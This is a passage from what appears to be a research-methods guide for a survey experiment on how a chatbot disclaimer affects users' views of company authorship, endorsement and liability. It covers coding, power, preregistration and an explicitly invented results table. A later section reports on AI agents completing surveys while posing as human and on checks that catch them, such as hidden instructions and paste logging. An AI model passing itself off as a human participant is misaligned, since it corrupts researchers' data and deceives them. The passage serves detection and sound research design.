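- The people or websites the AI got its information from
- Your internet provider
- Someone else (please say who)

This format lets people name several parties, or no one by answering "no" for every party. It also encourages people to say yes, a tendency that has inflated agreement by about 10% across several studies. To measure this tendency, the list includes the internet provider, which had nothing to do with the answer. Endorsement is split into two closed questions, "Did anyone at the company check this answer before you saw it?" and "Does the company agree with this advice?" The software randomises the order of the judgments and the parties, because people tend to favour the first option they see on a screen.

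The survey then shows people the parties they named and asks how sure they are about each, from 0 ("just guessing") to 100 ("certain"). The rating measures confidence in a factual belief when the question is about authorship or endorsement, but is closer to the strength of an opinion when the question is who should make up the loss.

The final question tests whether participants noticed the disclaimer. They choose which line appeared under the text box from five options: the disclaimer, the neutral line, "Experts review all answers", "none of these" and "don't know". Asking this earlier would draw attention to the disclaimer. The researchers should keep participants who missed the disclaimer in the main analysis. Those who noticed it are probably more careful readers, so comparing only them with everyone in the neutral group would undo the random assignment.

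### What did they mean by "ChatGPT"?

Two coders sort the open answers into categories. An answer can have more than one code if it names more than one party.

| Code | Examples |
|---|---|
| Participant | "Me", "I should have checked" |
| AI | "The bot", "a computer program" |
| Company | "OpenAI", "the people who made it", "whoever owns Larkwell" |
| Brand, meaning unclear | "ChatGPT", "Larkwell" |
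| Source | "The websites it copied", "some gardening blog" |
| Other party | "The government", "the researchers" |
| No one | "Nobody", "no one, it's just software" |
| Don't know | "No idea" |
| Unusable | Random letters, an answer to a different question |

"Whoever owns Larkwell" counts as the company because respondents don't have to know its name, just as people in the Eveready case didn't have to know the name Union Carbide. The hardest answer to code is "ChatGPT", which may mean the software or the company behind it. One of Seymour and colleagues' participants talked about "the Microsoft AI" and, in the next sentence, explained what "they" wanted "as a business". Another, who had been using Copilot, gave "ChatGPT told me this" as an example of something people shouldn't rely on. The name can also be a general word for chatbots, so someone in a Larkwell group who answers "ChatGPT" might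 mean "an AI" or might believe that Larkwell runs on OpenAI's model.

When an answer contains a brand name, the best solution is to ask what the person meant: "When you wrote 'ChatGPT', did you mean the computer program, the company behind it, both, or neither in particular?" This question comes after all the open questions, so that people don't learn the distinction while they are still answering them. Coders use the clarified meaning but keep a record of the original answer. If someone chooses "neither in particular", the answer stays in the unclear category. The researchers then report the main result twice, once counting the unclear answers as references to the company and once not.

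Careless coding of answers can ruin a good survey. In a case about Tropicana orange juice, an expert reported that 43% of respondents thought the advertising portrayed the juice as fresh-squeezed, but the judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. Two coders should therefore work separately, without knowing what the researchers expect or which group an answer came from. Software can replace all brand and company names with neutral labels before the coders start.

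The usual test of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two coders would sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 answers names the company. Both say yes to 60 and no to 110, so they agree on 170, or 85%. One coder says yes to 74 answers and the other to 76. If each had given that many yeses at random, they would have agreed on about 53% (0.37 × 0.38 + 0.63 × 0.62). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68, so the coding is less reliable than 85% agreement suggests. A target of 0.8 is reasonable. If the coders miss it, they should discuss their disagreements, clarify the rules and try again with fresh answers.

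An AI model could do much of this coding, as long as the researchers check its coding against that of people. Sehgal and colleagues used a model to classify ChatGPT conversations and compared its decisions with human ones for 100 survey submissions. The kappas for agreement were between 0.76 and 0.88.

### How many people?

Suppose 40% of the ChatGPT group with the neutral line say that the company approves of the answer, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. They accept a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. The number of people they need in each group is

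n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary at those two rates, and 0.10 is the drop the study should detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so about 355 people per group is a good figure.

This study needs more participants per group because it has three main outcomes: the shares of people who say that the company wrote the answer, that it approves of the answer, and that it should make up the loss. Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one will show an effect by chance. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a false positive by three, which raises the 1.96 to 2.39 and the group size to about 470.

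A 10-point fall may also be too much to expect. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the clear differences between ways of showing confidence or sources were mostly below 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be a fall from 40% to about 33%.

Testing whether the effect depends on the brand takes more people because the calculation involves four uncertain percentages instead of two.

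| What the study should detect | People per group | Total in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 40% to 30% for one brand | 355 | 1,420 |
| The same fall, allowing for three main outcomes | 470 | 1,880 |
| A fall from 40% to 33% for one brand | 740 | 2,960 |
| A fall of 10 points for ChatGPT and none for Larkwell | 730 | 2,920 |
| A fall of 10 points for ChatGPT and 5 for Larkwell | 2,880 | 11,520 |

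Recruiting 750 people per group, or 3,000 in total, would be enough for every row except the last. A study of that size could show that the disclaimer works for only one brand, but it would probably miss a five-point difference between brands.

### Pilot and preregistration

Before the main study, the researchers should try the questionnaire on 25 to 75 people, the usual range for a pilot, and ask some of them to think aloud as they answer. Even simple words can be unclear. When one survey asked people how many days a week they had butter, some wondered whether margarine counted, and reported butter use fell sharply once the question excluded margarine. "Approves" is much vaguer than "butter", so the pilot should find out whether people take it to mean checking the answer, agreeing with it or allowing it to appear.

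The researchers then preregister the study, which means publishing a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan should contain the three main outcomes, the number of participants, the coding rules and the reasons for excluding anyone. It should also define a firm belief, for instance as a certainty of 70 or more. The Squirt case showed how much the result can change when someone picks a coding rule after reading the answers. Researchers can still change their minds after preregistering, but readers can see that they did. Publishing the open answers, without personal details, lets readers try other coding rules.

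### Invented results

Suppose the study had 750 people in each group and produced these results. Answers that name the company come from the open questions, after people clarified what they meant by a brand name.

| Answer | ChatGPT, neutral line | ChatGPT, disclaimer | Larkwell, neutral line | Larkwell, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company wrote the answer | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| The company approves of it | 40% | 30% | 36% | 28% |
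| The company should make up the loss | 44% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| The participant deserves blame | 20% | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| Would complain to the company | 52% | 51% | 47% | 46% |

The clearest change is in endorsement. The share who thought the company approved of the answer fell by 10 points for ChatGPT (95% interval about 5 to 15) and by 8 points for Larkwell (3 to 13). Both results remain clear after correcting for testing three main outcomes. The fall was 2 points larger for ChatGPT, but the interval for that difference runs from 5 points smaller to 9 points larger. The researchers therefore found no clear difference between the brands, but couldn't conclude that the disclaimer works equally well for both.

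The disclaimer had no detectable effect on who people thought should make up the loss. The share who named the company fell by 2 points for ChatGPT, but the interval runs from a fall of 7 to a rise of 3, so a modest fall is still possible. The share who blamed themselves rose by 8 points for ChatGPT and 7 for Larkwell. Blame wasn't one of the main outcomes, so another study should confirm this rise before anyone relies on it.

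The certainty scores change how we should read the fall in endorsement. Suppose 16% of the ChatGPT group with the neutral line were at least 70% sure that the company approved, and another 24% believed it approved but were less sure, compared with 14% and 16% with the disclaimer. Most of the fall would then be among hesitant people, and the change in firm beliefs would be too small to distinguish from chance.

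The authorship figures depend heavily on the clarifying question. For example, another 57% of the ChatGPT group with the neutral line might have written only "ChatGPT" and, when asked, said they meant the program. A coder who took "ChatGPT" as the company's name would then have reported that 69% thought the company wrote the answer, instead of 12%.

Asking participants whether they noticed the disclaimer might also show how well users remember it. Suppose 45% of the ChatGPT participants who were shown the disclaimer recognised it, but so did 15% of those who weren't shown it. Some of that 15% were probably remembering it from their own use. A lower figure for the Larkwell participants who weren't shown it, say 6%, would support this explanation.

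The researchers could reasonably conclude that the disclaimer made fewer people think the company approved of the answer, mostly by weakening tentative beliefs. But this wouldn't show that people would excuse the company, since about as many participants as before wanted it to pay, and about as many would have sent it a complaint.

### Answers written by AI

Some participants may ask a chatbot to answer survey questions for them, or have an AI agent complete the whole survey. This would be a particular problem in a study of attribution, because a chatbot's answer to "who wrote this?" reflects its training rather than the participant's beliefs. Participants who open ChatGPT in another tab might also see its real disclaimer, even if the researchers had assigned them to the neutral line.

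The best evidence suggests that people rarely get such help. Sehgal and colleagues compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of these people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to get help, which is a concern for a study of chatbot users, but the 1% rate already comes from a sample of regular users. The true rate could be higher, since most of the participants also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

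Closed questions offer little protection against AI-assisted answers. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open ones. The risk of losing payment also seems to be a weak deterrent. Participants were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded.

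Estimates of fully automated answers vary more. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied 12 platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses probably came from chatbots, although the figure for Mechanical Turk was about 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in the result, and that Prolific's own check caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people.

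In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026), between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. But 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, so a failure doesn't prove that an AI answered. The two studies used different tests, which may explain some of the gap. Both found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters a lot.

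Random assignment limits how much automated answers distort comparisons between groups. If 10% of answers in every group came from software that ignored the disclaimer, a real fall of 10 points would appear as 9. If 1% did, it would appear as 9.9. Estimates of how many people hold a belief are more easily distorted. If 40% of human participants named the company and the software never did, a 10% share of automated answers would lower the reported figure to 36%. Automated answers can also exaggerate an effect if the disclaimer changes the software's answers more than it changes people's.

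No single check is enough to catch automated answers. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Some ran on the researchers' own computer for only the cost of electricity. A hidden instruction that only software could read caught five of the agents every time. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems, caught two others every time, and a record of attempts to paste text caught the remaining two. Together, the three checks would have caught all 360 runs. However, the test took place in early 2026, and newer agents may avoid these checks. Honest people also sometimes paste text.

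The agents' open answers differed from human ones far more than their ratings did, which is another reason to include open questions. But reading the answers may not identify a well-disguised agent. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance with agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several clues about a respondent's behavior worked better.

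Traditional attention checks, such as "select 'strongly agree' for this item", may no longer separate people from machines, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). Video checks are harder for agents. In an experiment by Celebi, Exley and colleagues (*Mission Possible*, 2026), cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of people on Prolific passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents. *Mission Possible* also recommends recruiting in two stages, first giving many people a short unrelated survey and then inviting only those who answered it well.

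A drawback of two-stage recruitment for this study is that people who pass strict checks may also be the ones who read disclaimers. The researchers should reject only clear failures and run the video check before assigning anyone to a group. They can't record pasting until people start answering, so they should decide whom to exclude for it without looking at each person's group.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recommends telling participants not to use AI, asking them afterwards whether they did, and recording keystrokes. Since this survey contains a chatbot, the instruction should be "Please use only the assistant on this page." Xu and Malkin found that AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take part, but the agents in Rilla and colleagues' test rarely identified themselves, probably because they were instructed to pose as human.

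### Simulated participants

Researchers could also replace the 3,000 people with an AI model and tell it to answer as a 45-year-old nurse, then a 20-year-old student, and so on. This would be quick and cheap, but the results wouldn't be evidence of what users believe. Rilla and colleagues' agents gave ratings that looked fairly human, but their open answers didn't, so a simulation can look convincing on closed questions and still be wrong. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), models playing different roles expressed plausibly different preferences, but the differences between roles disappeared when GPT-5 answered questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

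Language models are especially poor substitutes for human participants in a study of attribution. The study needs to find out what people don't know, such as who owns ChatGPT, or haven't noticed, such as the line under the text box. A model probably learned during training who built ChatGPT, and it processes every word on the page. Its developers may also have trained it to describe itself and them in a particular way.

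Researchers can still use simulated participants to rehearse the study. A rehearsal can show that the software skips a question or assigns people to the wrong group, and it can produce practice answers for the coders. The researchers should label these answers as simulated and delete them before the study begins.

### Other languages and later years

A translated questionnaire has to preserve the distinctions between the judgments. In Spanish, for example, *responsable* can mean the person in charge or the person at fault. Asking who deserves blame and who should make up the loss avoids the word in both languages. Two translators should work separately and then compare versions with the researchers. Translating the questionnaire back into English is a useful check, but it can miss a word that matches the English one in a dictionary but means something different in conversation. Asking a few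 local users to think aloud as they answer would be a better test. Researchers should also compare the size of the disclaimer's effect across countries before comparing the percentages, because people in some countries are more willing to choose "don't know" or agree with items on a list.

A study of ChatGPT's disclaimer should record the date, the model version, the exact wording and a picture of every screen, because products change faster than researchers publish. The assistants used in Warren and colleagues' June 2025 experiment, for example, had changed by the time it was published in 2026. Researchers who repeat a study a year later should show some participants the old page and others the current one. If responses to the old page differ from the previous year's, users have probably changed. The product is the likelier cause if responses differ only between the two pages.

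### What the design can't show

The results would apply to one short conversation about a minor mistake. They couldn't show what happens when someone has used an assistant every day for a year, or follows bad medical advice. They also wouldn't cover people who receive an AI's answer from someone else and never see the disclaimer, or people the answer is about, such as Mark Walters.

Because OpenAI both built ChatGPT and runs it, the study couldn't show whether users distinguish a developer from a deployer. To test that, the researchers would need something like the shop's chatbot, and they would show the name of the model's developer to one group but not to another. They would also need extra questions to learn whether the disclaimer changes beliefs about authority or about what caused the loss.

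Researchers could use the certainty scores to identify many of the guesses, but not to tell whether a participant who is 80% sure that OpenAI approves of an answer had ever thought about it before the survey. A participant who names OpenAI as the place to complain may never complain about a real loss of £30. OpenAI's records of complaints from before and after it changed a disclaimer would be better evidence of whether users complain.

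Nor could the study establish whether OpenAI really approved of an answer or ought to pay for it.
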